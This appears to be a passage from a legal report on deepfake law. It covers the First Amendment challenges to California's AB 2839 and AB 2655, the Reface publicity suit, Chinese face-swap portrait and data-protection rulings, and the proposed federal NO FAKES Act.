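Two Supreme Court decisions are central to the constitutional argument. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, the preacher Jerry Falwell sued over a mock interview with him. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have taken the interview as fact, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The Court threw out the award. Chief Justice William Rehnquist described the long American tradition of cruel political cartoons and reasoned that jurors have no principled way to separate an outrageous cartoon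 from an acceptable one, so they would tend to punish views they disliked.

*Falwell* protects satire that nobody believes, but not false statements of fact made knowingly or recklessly. A realistic forgery of a politician seems to be such a statement, so a state defending an election law can cite *Falwell* too.

*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) is a bigger problem for the states. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water district board, introduced himself at a meeting as a retired marine with the Congressional Medal of Honor, though he had never served. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about having a military medal, and the Court struck the law down six to three. Four justices held that the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements. The government may punish particular kinds, such as fraud and defamation, which usually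 involve some definite harm. For other lies, the four justices preferred that people answer with the truth, and suggested that an online list of medal winners would expose most impostors.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, provided the other two votes and used a less demanding test. But Breyer was especially wary of prosecutions over political lies. He acknowledged that such lies are more likely to change how people vote, but said the power to punish them is also more dangerous because officials can use it against their opponents.

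California's best answer is that a realistic forgery is more like impersonation than opinion. When an opponent calls a candidate corrupt, voters know who is speaking and can allow for the bias. They can't do that with a forged recording of the candidate admitting to taking bribes, because the accusation seems to come from the candidate, who would have no reason to invent it. A truthful denial is also less effective, since a guilty candidate would deny a real recording too. The justices in *Alvarez* accepted that governments can punish people who impersonate officials.

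The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2025) made this comparison in a brief defending one of California's newer laws, and Campaign Legal Center's *Kohls v. Bonta* likewise describes that law as aimed at deepfakes that impersonate candidates. The comparison is convincing for a forgery passed off as real but not for a parody, because the comedian wants the audience to realize that the politician is not speaking. A law based on impersonation therefore has to distinguish forgery from parody reliably, and California's 2024 laws did this badly.

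### "The ultimate diversity hire"

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan," published a fake campaign advertisement for Vice President Kamala Harris. An AI imitation of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire" and tells viewers that anyone who criticizes her is sexist and racist, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by Kohls's lawyers. The voice also calls her a "deep state puppet." Kohls put "PARODY" in the title. Elon Musk then reposted the video to a far larger audience without describing it as a parody.

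Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that such a video "should be illegal." On September 17 he signed AB 2839, which regulated people who distribute altered election media, and AB 2655, which regulated the platforms that carry it. He announced that he had "just signed a bill to make this illegal in the state of California," as quoted in *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026). Kohls sued within minutes. The satirical website The Babylon Bee, the lawyer and commentator Kelly Chang Rickert, the video platform Rumble and Musk's company X later brought their own suits, and the court combined them.

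AB 2839 kept AB 730's basic idea but loosened most of the limits on its scope. It extended the restricted period from 60 days before an election to 120, and covered elected officials, election workers and voting machines as well as candidates. A plaintiff no longer had to show that the distributor meant to hurt a candidate or deceive a voter, only that the content was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to undermine confidence in the result. AB 730 had let only the candidate sue, but AB 2839 let anyone who received the video sue, even over a repost, and collect damages and attorney's fees.

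The legislature also dropped AB 730's exemption for satire. A parody that could be mistaken for real footage was now lawful only with a notice that it "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody," in type as large as the largest text in the video.

### Why AB 2839 failed

Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel," according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. On August 29, 2025, he held that the entire law violated the First Amendment and California's free-speech clause (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025).

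Both sides agreed that the law had to survive at least strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, because it singled out speech about elections. Under that test, a state must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez found that California had a compelling interest because deepfakes can mislead voters, and he mentioned the robocalls in which a fake President Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the January 2024 primary.

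California failed the second half of the test because AB 2839 covered too much speech that caused no definite harm. The state compared its law to defamation and fraud. Mendez, relying on *Alvarez*, replied that fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was injured by it, and that defamation law lets the injured person sue, not everyone who saw the publication. The Electronic Privacy Information Center had conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than laws against impersonation. Mendez suggested several narrower laws, including one limited to lies about when, where or how to vote and another that only an injured candidate could enforce.

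The judge also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. This point is weaker than it seems, since defamation law also punishes only damaging lies and is not generally considered unconstitutional for that reason. The lack of any real injury weakened California's case most.

Mendez was also too optimistic about the alternatives. He listed privacy law, copyright and defamation as existing remedies for people in altered videos, but politicians seldom own the copyright in the footage, and defamation cases end long after the election. He also relied on the plaintiffs' expert, who cited X's Community Notes fact-checking feature and its Grok chatbot as solutions already in use. California's expert had testified that false videos stay in people's minds and spread too fast for governments to correct. Mendez should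 have given that dispute more attention, although the state had the burden of proof.

Existing impersonation laws also have limits. New Hampshire prosecutors charged Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the Biden robocalls, with offenses that included impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in 2025. Federal regulators fined him $6 million under rules about misleading caller ID.

AB 2839 was also unconstitutionally vague. Whether a video hurts a candidate can depend on who is watching. Mendez gave the example of a fake clip in which a candidate calls for open borders, which might please the candidate's supporters and alienate others. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not take a position on whether the law covered Kohls's Harris video, which the governor had promised to make illegal. That made it difficult to argue that an ordinary comedian could tell what the law allowed.

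California did not appeal this ruling, according to *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) by Alliance Defending Freedom, which represents several of the plaintiffs. The order bars the state from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs. Other parodists can cite the ruling as persuasive precedent, but the injunction does not cover them. Kohls did not challenge AB 730. That law is easier to defend because it requires intent, exempts satire and limits who can sue, though it too singles out speech about candidates.

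### How a label spoils a joke

California argued that it was not banning parody because comedians only had to add a disclaimer, but Mendez answered that the disclaimer "would kill the joke."

Deadpan parody works when the audience first takes the speaker seriously, then notices that something is off, and laughs on working out what it is. A notice on screen from the first second gives the joke away before they can work it out. Peele's video has the same structure, although it is more of a warning than a joke. If Obama had been a candidate and AB 2839 had been in force, the video would have needed a label before the screen split. Viewers would then have known from the start that it was fake, and would have learned much less about how easily they could be fooled.

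Mendez also found that AB 2839's size rule would have made the notice fill the whole screen on many of the plaintiffs' videos. The Ninth Circuit had earlier rejected a San Francisco rule requiring health warnings to cover 20% of soda advertisements, and those warnings did not take space from a joke.

A label does not ruin every parody. Kohls voluntarily labeled the Harris video, and *Hustler* printed a small disclaimer under the Falwell interview, but each chose the wording and placement. States want a more durable label because a word in a title, like the one Kohls used, can disappear when someone else reposts the video. A small permanent mark might have been a reasonable compromise. California asked Judge Mendez to strike only the type-size rule and keep the rest of the labeling requirement. He refused because the remaining law would have required labels on satire but not on humorless fakes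 made to deceive.

Similar laws in other states have also been challenged in court. Hawaii's Act 191 prohibited recklessly distributing deceptive altered media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. A federal judge struck it down on January 30, 2026, in another case brought by The Babylon Bee (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) called the decision an important victory for satire. In August, the site sued over New Mexico's disclosure law, arguing that a label "spoils the joke" (The New York Sun, *Babylon Bee Sues New Mexico Over Law Requiring Disclosures on AI-Generated Satire*). That autumn, there were still no federal rules on AI in elections (Shapanka, *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*).

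### AB 2655 and the platforms

AB 2655, which failed for a different reason, applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. It required them to give residents a way to report deceptive election media and to answer each report within 36 hours. If a reported video met the law's definition and appeared in the 120 days before an election, the platform had to remove it within 72 hours, along with any copies that surfaced later. Outside that period, and for some advertisements, the platform only had to add a label. Candidates, officials and public prosecutors could ask a court to order a platform to comply.

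Unlike AB 2839, this law exempted satire and parody. But it did not define either term, so platforms had to decide what qualified. They also had to know who was running and what each candidate had really said. The court counted at least 866 candidates covered by the law in the 2026 elections. Platforms could be taken to court for removing too little but faced no penalty for removing too much. Critics of the federal Take It Down Act worry about the same incentive to over-remove.

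X Corp. gave the Ninth Circuit some difficult examples. In one clip from August 2024, Harris's campaign quoted JD Vance, the Republican vice-presidential candidate, as saying that the charge of being anti-union sometimes fits Republicans. The clip stopped just before he added that it did not fit him or Trump. Every word was real, as in the Pelosi video, but the edit changed the meaning. It is unclear whether AB 2655 would have required platforms to remove the clip.

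On August 5, 2025, Mendez ruled from the bench that Section 230 overrides all of AB 2655. Section 230 bars states from treating websites as the publishers of their users' posts, and deciding whether to remove or label other people's videos is what a publisher does. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) put the ruling into effect. California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 covers. Mendez never decided whether the law also violated the First Amendment.

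California appealed on September 19, 2025. It argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers, because the law leaves them no editorial choice about the videos it covers. X Corp. replies that taking away a publisher's choice is how a state makes it liable for publishing. X's argument is stronger, because on California's theory a state could avoid Section 230 by making its removal orders strict enough. Congress could impose a removal duty itself, as it did for intimate images in the Take It Down Act, because Section 230 blocks inconsistent state laws but not later federal ones.

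The platforms and satirists filed their answering briefs on March 11, 2026, and some also asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the result on First Amendment grounds. Alliance Defending Freedom points out that California conceded in the trial court that AB 2655, like AB 2839, must survive strict scrutiny. Even if the state wins on Section 230, it must still explain why a law that gives platforms 72 hours to decide whether a video is satire is the least restrictive way to protect an election.

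## Face-swap apps in court: Reface in California and its Chinese counterparts

Unlike Christopher Kohls, who wanted people to hear Kamala Harris in his video, people who use a face-swap app usually want to see themselves. Reface, a smartphone app made by NeoCortext, takes a clip of an actor or television personality and replaces the celebrity's face with the user's. The body, clothes and scene stay the same.

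This makes it harder to say what the app has taken. Publicity cases usually start from a recognizable face or voice, and a finished Reface clip may have neither. But the app still depends on celebrities, since few people would pay to put their face on an extra's body. Kyland Young, a reality-television contestant, sued NeoCortext in California in 2023, and his claim survived an early challenge. Two Chinese models brought similar claims against another app in Beijing the same year. They lost on the right to their own image but won on data protection.

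### What remains without the face

Later developers trained one system on a huge number of faces in advance, so that it could put any user into any clip within seconds without new training for each pair of faces. The system converts a single selfie into a list of numbers that represents the user's facial identity. It then redraws the face in the clip to match those numbers, keeping the original pose and expression.

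A face swap changes little outside the face. If the person whose face was replaced sues under California's section 3344, the claim depends partly on whether viewers can still recognize them. For photographs, the statute requires that someone looking with the naked eye can reasonably determine that the picture shows the person complaining.

The Ninth Circuit had allowed claims without a recognizable face before. In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (1974), a cigarette commercial used a photograph of a racing driver in his car. The advertiser had changed the car's number, and viewers could not make out the driver's features, but some people recognized him from the car's distinctive markings. In *Newcombe v. Adolf Coors Co.* (1998), a beer advertisement showed a drawing of a baseball pitcher in an invented uniform. His face was indistinct, but the court let former Dodgers star Don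 Newcombe take his claim to a jury because the pitcher had Newcombe's stance.

Both men had an advantage over Young, because no one else's face appeared in their place. A Reface clip shows the user's face, often to friends who know the user and may never have watched Young's show. Young's better evidence was what users saw before the swap, since they could use the search bar to find clips in the app's library that showed his own face.

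A film actor in costume could have more trouble suing over the finished clip. Reface's opening screens showed a user's face on Johnny Depp's Captain Jack Sparrow and Robert Downey Jr.'s Iron Man, and much of what remains of the original in those pictures is a character that a studio owns. In *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), the Ninth Circuit let two actors from the sitcom *Cheers* sue over robots in airport bars because they said the robots looked like them, even though the bar company had a license for the characters. An actor whose face has been replaced would have to show a resemblance in something other than the face.

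### A free clip as an advertisement

Young's lawyers, Fisher, Bogdanovich, Fraietta and colleagues (2023), filed the *Class Action Complaint* on April 3, 2023. Young lived in Los Angeles, had been a finalist on season 23 of CBS's *Big Brother* and had about 130,000 Instagram followers. He sued on behalf of every California resident whose name, voice or likeness had appeared in the app's clips since April 3, 2021. The class excluded people who had consented and people who had bought a subscription, presumably because subscribers had accepted the app's terms.

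The lawyers asked for at least $750 per violation. With one violation each, about 6,700 people would bring the total above $5 million, the minimum for this kind of class action in federal court. One reason to sue as a group is that Young alone might have won less than his lawyers would charge for a few hours' work.

According to the complaint, Reface showed new users the words "Become Anyone You Wished to Be." It then gave them a library of clips, which NeoCortext said it had compiled from GIF sites and video search services. The user chose a clip, uploaded a picture and clicked "Swap Face." On the free version, the result carried the app's logo and the words "made with reface app." A button underneath for removing the watermark led to a payment screen, where a subscription cost $5.99 a week or $36.99 for life.

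The lawyers called these free clips teasers. They argued that the clips advertised the subscription because the watermark spoiled the picture, which gave users a reason to pay, and because friends who were sent the clips learned about the app. The lawyers also argued that the paid version was itself a product containing Young's likeness.

The plaintiff's lawyers were careful to say that the case was not about whether deepfake technology was legal or what users made with it. This was sensible, because challenging users' clips would have invited a First Amendment defense.

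Lawyers have similarly used publicity statutes against companies that sell information about people. In February 2026 an Illinois trial judge dismissed one of these suits, holding that the company could not be liable under the state's publicity statute because it charged for its trial subscription, even though the price was only $1, according to Ice Miller's *Court Dismisses Illinois Right of Publicity Act Class Action*. NeoCortext gave its watermarked clips away, so the ruling would be little use to it even in Illinois. In California a small charge would help even less, because section 3344 also covers the use of a likeness in a product.

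### A searchable library and what the company knew

NeoCortext asked the trial court to dismiss the case and filed an anti-SLAPP motion, an early challenge that California allows against lawsuits over speech. Judge Wesley Hsu denied both on September 5, 2023, in an order that FindLaw reprints as *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc*. The company appealed three days later. Three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously affirmed Hsu's decision on December 5, 2024, in *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc*.

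In a California state court, Young would have needed evidence to defeat the anti-SLAPP motion. Federal judges apply a lighter standard when the defendant attacks only the legal basis of a claim, as NeoCortext did. They assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and ask whether those allegations would support the claim, so neither court decided how Reface worked.

Hsu accepted that the case involved speech, but he thought the speakers were the users, who expressed themselves by making clips. NeoCortext helped them by supplying Young's image, and that was enough to satisfy the first step of the anti-SLAPP procedure. The Ninth Circuit assumed without deciding that this step was satisfied. Hsu rejected the company's separate argument that its software was protected speech, because Young was not objecting to the software.

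Section 3344 applies only to someone who uses a likeness "knowingly." NeoCortext argued that this meant knowing it was using Young's likeness in particular, which a company that collects clips automatically could deny. The Ninth Circuit ruled that Young's claim could go ahead even on that reading. He had alleged that users could search the library for specific people and that it contained clips of him, so a jury could infer that the company knew.

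This may be harder to prove than to allege. At the hearing before Hsu, NeoCortext said the complaint did not specifically allege that the app had indexed Young's images. The app might only have searched the web for whatever name a user typed. Hsu replied that the difference could affect whether the company was ultimately liable, but that he did not need to resolve it yet. A company that files clips under Young's name has chosen to offer him to its users, but it can better argue that it did not know who would appear if it only passes searches to an outside service, although it makes money either way.

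### Young's likeness in someone else's footage

NeoCortext's most ambitious argument was that copyright law barred Young's claim because Young did not own the *Big Brother* footage. Section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Without such a rule, every actor in a scene could use state law to veto a film studio's license of it. NeoCortext said Young was claiming that kind of veto.

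Ninth Circuit judges use a two-step test to decide whether copyright law preempts a state-law claim. They first ask whether the claim concerns something that copyright law covers, such as a photograph or a film. If it does, they ask whether the state right is equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the rights to copy, distribute and display the work. Copyright law preempts the claim only if both answers are yes.

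These claims are difficult because a picture of a person is both a copyrighted work and a likeness. In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), the clothing company put an old photograph of surfers in its catalog to promote a surfing theme. The surfers could pursue their claims because they objected to the use of their names and faces to sell clothes. In *Maloney v. T3Media* (2017), former college basketball players sued a company that sold digital copies of photographs of them. They lost because they were trying to stop the sale of the photographs themselves. The singer Debra Laws had lost for a similar reason in *Laws v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2006), after Sony licensed part of her recording for use in a new song.

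Hsu and the Ninth Circuit both treated Young's claim like the surfers'. The appeals court reasoned that a person's name and likeness are not a "work of authorship" and that the watermarked clips plausibly advertised the subscription. Young was therefore objecting to the misuse of his identity and not merely to the use of someone's footage.

This is convincing for the free version. The paid version is a harder case, because its clips have no watermark and advertise nothing. Subscribers pay for altered footage, which looks more like the sale of photographs in *Maloney*. Young could answer that nobody in *Maloney* had turned the players into material for a new product. Hsu was willing to treat the clips as merchandise, but the Ninth Circuit based its explanation on the watermark and did not discuss the paid clips separately. If NeoCortext had sold only subscriptions, the preemption argument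 would have been considerably stronger.

Winning on preemption would have protected the company from Young's claim, but the owners of the footage could still sue it for copyright infringement. The complaint mentions no license from CBS.

### Paris Hilton's head and Kyland Young's body

NeoCortext also relied on California's transformative use test, which protects a work that adds enough to a celebrity's likeness. The company argued that transformation was the whole purpose of Reface, since the result was a new work without Young's face. Hsu answered that only the face changed. In at least some clips, the rest of Young's body remained in the setting that had made him famous.

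Hsu compared the clips to the greeting card in *Hilton v. Hallmark Cards* (2010). Hallmark had put a photograph of Paris Hilton's head on a cartoon waitress's body and added her catchphrase. At an early stage of the case, the Ninth Circuit had refused to protect the card because the scene closely resembled an episode of Hilton's reality show in which she worked as a waitress. Hsu thought the card was arguably more transformative than anything Reface produced.

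The comparison with Hilton's case is weaker than it sounds, because people recognize one another mainly by their faces and Hallmark kept Hilton's face. The Ninth Circuit relied instead on Sam Keller's case over college football video games, reasoning that Reface also showed Young in the role he was known for. But Keller's avatar copied his physical characteristics, while Reface removes Young's face, the characteristic that best identifies him.

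Still, NeoCortext needed this defense only if viewers could recognize Young, because otherwise the clip would contain no likeness of him to transform. Recognition would also mean that something important of his was still there, which weakened the defense. Hsu thought NeoCortext wanted viewers to recognize him, since the "shock value" came from seeing the user's face on Young's body in a familiar situation. That plausibly explains why someone would choose Iron Man, but it is less obvious that a user's friends would get the same shock from a contestant on *Big Brother*. Young may need a survey or other evidence to show that people recognize him in the altered clips.

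Both courts decided only that a jury could find the clips not transformative. Hsu said the evidence might eventually show that they were transformative.

On appeal, NeoCortext also raised a traditional First Amendment defense. The Ninth Circuit declined to consider it because the company had not properly raised it before Hsu. The judges explained in a footnote that this defense is separate from transformative use, even though both come from concern for free speech. They cited the case that protected the film *The Hurt Locker*, in which the court asked whether California had a strong enough reason to restrict the film and did not use the transformative use test.

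That question could matter more than any the court answered. NeoCortext could argue that it gives people material for jokes, and that they will make far fewer if a state requires the company to get permission from everyone in every clip. Young would reply that he objects to the company's advertising. Both sides have a problem because the same picture is both the joke and the advertisement.

### The case since December 2024

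The Ninth Circuit's ruling is an unpublished memorandum, so it generally does not bind judges in other cases. Lawyers for other celebrities can still cite its reasoning, and it helps them mainly by showing that the owner of a face-swap app cannot count on ending a publicity suit before the plaintiff can see the company's records.

Bloomberg Law's *Novel AI Face-Swapping App Challenge Can Resume in Federal Court* (2024) reported that the case would go back to the trial court. The Fashion Law's *From ChatGPT to Getty v. Stability AI* (2026), a running list of AI lawsuits with entries up to January 2026, mentions no later development in the case, such as a trial, a settlement or a decision on whether Young can represent the other Californians in the app.

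The appeal took fifteen months. The Fashion Law's list of court filings shows an agreement to pause the case on the day NeoCortext appealed. Judge Roopali Desai agreed with the result but wrote separately that the company should not have been able to appeal so early. She argued that early appeals give defendants two chances at the same argument, one mid-case and one after final judgment, while plaintiffs wait. In October 2025 a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit adopted that position in *Gopher Media LLC v. Melone*. Under that decision, an app company that loses an anti-SLAPP motion in a California federal court normally has to keep defending the case before it can appeal.

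### Zao and the users' own faces

The Chinese face-swap app Zao came out on August 30, 2019, before Young had appeared on *Big Brother*. Within days it was the most downloaded free app in Apple's Chinese store. Users supplied a selfie, and the app put their face into a scene from a film or television series. A demonstration in which a user replaced Leonardo DiCaprio in several films spread widely on Twitter.

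The outcry that followed was about users' own images rather than DiCaprio's. Zao's terms gave the company free, permanent and irrevocable rights over the material users uploaded, including the right to pass it on to others. Many people in China paid by face scan and worried about what a stranger could do with a good copy of their face. Alipay, a major payment service, had to assure customers that a face-swap would not get past its system. The messaging service WeChat restricted links to Zao. The app's developer, which had ties to the dating-app company Momo, apologized and rewrote the terms. China's industry ministry summoned Momo to discuss data protection.

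Zao's original terms also tried to make users responsible for celebrities' consent, by requiring anyone who swapped a face to guarantee that the holder of the portrait rights had agreed. No ordinary user could have obtained DiCaprio's permission for an eight-second clip, and the company that offered the clip was in a much better position to ask. The clause might have helped Zao blame a user afterwards, but it could not make up for DiCaprio's lack of consent.

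### A portrait right without a profit requirement

When Zao came out, Chinese law protected portraits mainly against commercial use. The 1986 General Principles of the Civil Law prohibited using a citizen's portrait for profit without consent. A hobbyist who gave away face-swap videos could therefore argue in China, much as in California, that the use was not commercial.

The National People's Congress dropped the profit requirement when it adopted the Civil Code on May 28, 2020. The code took effect on January 1, 2021. Article 1018 gives every natural person a right in his or her portrait. It defines a portrait as an external image, in a video, sculpture, painting or other medium, by which others can identify a particular person. Article 1019 forbids defacing a portrait or forging one with information technology. It also forbids making, using or publishing a portrait without consent, unless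 the law provides otherwise.

Under these articles, the r/deepfakes users could not have defended themselves by saying that they charged nothing and labeled their videos as fake.

Article 1020 allows people to use published portraits without consent as far as necessary for personal study, art appreciation, teaching and research. It also allows news reports that cannot avoid showing the person and uses that protect the public interest, but it has no specific exception for parody. The artists who made the Kim Kardashian video would have had to argue that mocking an influencer serves the public interest, which is less certain than the protection American courts give to parody.

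Article 1019 also resolves the copyright conflict that NeoCortext raised, in favor of the person portrayed. The owner of a work that contains someone's portrait may not publish, copy, distribute or exhibit the portrait without that person's consent. A Chinese plaintiff in the position of the *Maloney* athletes can therefore object to the sale itself, though a contract or one of the exceptions may give the defendant a defense.

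In January 2023, regulators added a rule that face-editing services must remind users to inform the person whose face they are editing and to get that person's separate consent.

### The Beijing templates

The two models who sued in Beijing, surnamed Liao and Wu according to Global Times, made short videos in the style of ancient China. In early 2023, after finding their videos in the same app, they filed separate cases at the Beijing Internet Court, which hears online disputes. The app's operator had turned the videos into templates, and users paid to put their own faces into them. China Daily quotes Sun Mingxi, a judge of the court, calling the result Beijing's first judgment on an infringement involving AI face-swapping software.

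The operator had already replaced the women's faces when it made the templates. According to World IP Review, it kept other elements of the videos, including the women's hairstyles, clothing and movements, the lighting and the camera changes. The women argued that this was still their image.

On June 20, 2024, the court rejected that claim. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, explains that the templates reproduced the women's movements and physical appearance, but viewers could not identify the women because the facial features were different. An image that does not identify anyone is not a portrait under Article 1018, so the operator had not infringed their portrait rights.

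The women won instead because the operator had misused their personal information. It had made the templates from videos that showed their real faces, and a face is personal information under China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. The operator argued that it had not processed the facial information itself, since another company had supplied the face-swapping technology. The court still held the operator responsible, because it had collected the videos and used them to create templates without permission. The court ordered it to stop, apologize and pay 3,500 yuan, or about $482.

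The two parts of the judgment are consistent because the claims depended on different facts. The portrait claim depended on what viewers could see in the template, where the women's faces no longer appeared. For the personal information claim, what mattered was how the operator had made the template, since software has to find and analyze a face before replacing it. A company that replaces a face thoroughly can therefore avoid a portrait claim, but not a personal information claim.

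American law has no close equivalent for someone in Young's position. In 2023, users of Lensa, an app that turns selfies into portraits, sued its maker under Illinois's biometric data statute. A judge sent the dispute to private arbitration, The Fashion Law reports. Those plaintiffs, like Zao's critics, were worried about faces they had uploaded themselves.

### How different were the two courts?

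The Beijing court required a face, or something else that identified the women just as clearly, while the Ninth Circuit was prepared to let a jury decide that a man's body in a familiar role was enough. This fits a wider difference between the two systems. In Vanna White's case, the Ninth Circuit had thought that even a robot could evoke Michael Jordan. When Jordan challenged the trademarks of a Chinese sportswear company, he won on his name, but China's Supreme People's Court held in 2020 that a black silhouette of a player was not his portrait, because nothing in it identified him personally.

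But differences in the facts make the Beijing and California decisions easier to reconcile. Users of the Beijing app saw templates that no longer showed the women's faces, while Reface users, according to the complaint, could search the library for Young and see his own face there. A Beijing judge could therefore find that the library used Young's portrait without consent, whatever happened to his face afterwards. An American judge might find the women unrecognizable in the templates, particularly since they could not point to a role on national television.

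At least one Chinese ruling supports that reading of the law. WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, summarizes a case in which the court held that an app developer infringes the portrait right by offering someone's portrait for face-swapping without that person's permission. Removing the app from the stores afterwards was not automatically a defense. Infringement seems to depend on whether the app offers a recognizable person at any stage, so developers could avoid liability for portraits by hiring anonymous performers or swapping the original faces before anyone sees them.

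The Beijing Internet Court applies the same idea of recognition to voices, which the Civil Code protects by reference to the rules on portraits. The court's collection of AI cases, published by China IP Law Update (2025), includes a suit by a voice performer named Yin. The court ruled for Yin in April 2024 because listeners could connect an AI product's voice with the performer. Liao and Wu, by contrast, failed because the operator had removed the features that identified them.

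The women might have done better under copyright law. A face-swap leaves a filmmaker's arrangement of clothing, movement, lighting and camera work almost intact. In the Jiading district of Shanghai, a photographer sued the developer of an applet, a small program inside a larger app, for face-swapping 13 classical-style videos. CMS's *Anonymised individual v Anonymised applet developer* reports that users could view and download the altered videos. The photographer claimed the exclusive right to make the works available online and won. China's Supreme People's Court included the ruling among its typical intellectual property cases for 2024, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC’s 2024 Typical IP Cases Include AI Face-Swap Ruling* (2025).

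A copyright claim does not require anyone to recognize the person in the video. Liao and Wu had published the videos that the Beijing app copied, so if they owned the copyright, they could have sued over everything the operator kept from those videos. Young could not have brought such a claim because someone else owned the footage of him.

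## The NO FAKES Act: a proposed federal right

The NO FAKES Act, a bill before Congress, would give everyone the same federal right to decide who may publish a realistic computer-made copy of their face or voice. Without such a right, Kyland Young had to sue Reface under a California statute that does not mention digital replicas. Someone in another state might have had a better law, a worse one or none. In 2018, SAG-AFTRA asked New York for a similar law. Disney and the studios' trade association helped defeat it, but both now support the federal bill.

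### Four versions in three years

In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve," a song that used clones of Drake's and the Weeknd's voices. Their record company then faced the same copyright problem that Roc Nation had with the Jay-Z recordings.

That July, SAG-AFTRA's actors went on strike, partly over digital replicas. According to *No Fakes Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill, the union alleged that the studios wanted to use actors' likenesses forever and would try to replace background actors in particular. The studios' bargaining group disputed that account of its proposal. The two sides settled in November with an agreement that included rules for replicas, but a union contract binds only the companies that sign it, not advertisers in other industries or hobbyists.

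Four senators, Democrats Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Thom Tillis, published a draft of the NO FAKES Act in October 2023. They introduced it as a bill in July 2024, and new versions followed in April 2025 and May 2026. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a guide by the law firm Manatt, explains that the early versions would have made platforms remove replicas on request but given the person who posted them no formal way to object. The 2026 version would let that person object formally.

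The sponsors want to require consent for replicas, not ban them. At a May 2025 hearing, Klobuchar said the country singer Randy Travis had used AI "in such a positive way," according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Holds Hearing on AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act*. Travis, who had lost most of his speech to a stroke, had released a new song with an AI version of his old voice.

### What the studios got

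The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade group, supported the 2024 bill, as did SAG-AFTRA, according to Millman and Kilkenny of The Hollywood Reporter. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists Disney among the endorsers of the current version, along with Getty Images and the Authors Guild, which had also opposed New York's bills.

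The federal bill covers nearly any realistic replica shown to the public, whether in a film or not. New York's 2018 bill covered a replica in a scripted film only if it gave the clear impression that the person was playing a fictional character. The federal right is therefore no narrower for the studios, but its list of exceptions is better for them.

The studios' main worry in 2018 had been biographical dramas, which New York's proposed exceptions for replicas did not mention. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), the text that the Judiciary Committee reported on June 24, exempts a replica that represents someone as himself or herself "in a documentary or in a historical or biographical manner." It allows "some degree of fictionalization." This is less generous to documentaries than New York's proposal, which would have allowed them any degree of fictionalization, but the studios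 needed help with dramas.

The exemption does not apply if the replica creates the false impression that the work is an authentic recording in which the person took part. If FX had put Olivia de Havilland's own face into *Feud*, it could probably have used the exemption for the series, but not for a clip presented as real footage.

The bill also lets a studio show the replica in a trailer, provided it is relevant to the film. Instead of the undefined word "pornographic," which the studios attacked in 2018, the bill uses a definition of sexually explicit conduct from federal criminal law. The exceptions for news, biography and satire do not apply to a replica that depicts such conduct. A producer therefore still needs consent to put a digital copy of a real person in a sex scene, but can now check the definition to see which scenes are covered.

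The exemption is narrower for music, which benefits record companies most. A biographical film about a singer could show a digital version of her talking without her family's consent. But the exemption doesn't apply if the film sets a cloned recording of her singing to the picture, unless the First Amendment protects the use.

At a Senate hearing in April 2024, Ben Sheffner, a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, used *Forrest Gump* to show what a badly written law might cover. The film alters old footage so that its hero meets real presidents. Under the bill's current text, the filmmakers could argue that President Kennedy appears as himself in a historical manner, with "some degree" of fictionalization. They would probably win, though someone could still sue over what "some degree" means.

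The exceptions are probably only part of the explanation. The studios had already promised actors consent rules after the 2023 strike, so a federal consent rule would burden them less than it would have in 2018. It would also bind competitors that had made no such promise. And it would give studios some recourse against strangers who put their stars into fake scenes, although the star would normally have to bring the claim.

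### Sora 2 without a statute

OpenAI showed what a company could do without such a law when it released Sora 2 on September 30, 2025. The model turns written descriptions into video with sound, and it came with an app for sharing the results. Living people were supposed to appear only after they had recorded themselves and given permission, but this protection did not cover historical figures.

The permission system did not stop users from making videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, who had not agreed to appear. Cranston raised the issue with SAG-AFTRA. On October 20, he, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its controls and repeated its support for the NO FAKES Act.

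Users had also made videos that mocked Martin Luther King Jr., and his daughter Bernice King asked people to stop. On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of him while it improved its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged a free-speech interest in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likenesses. It said other estates could opt out.

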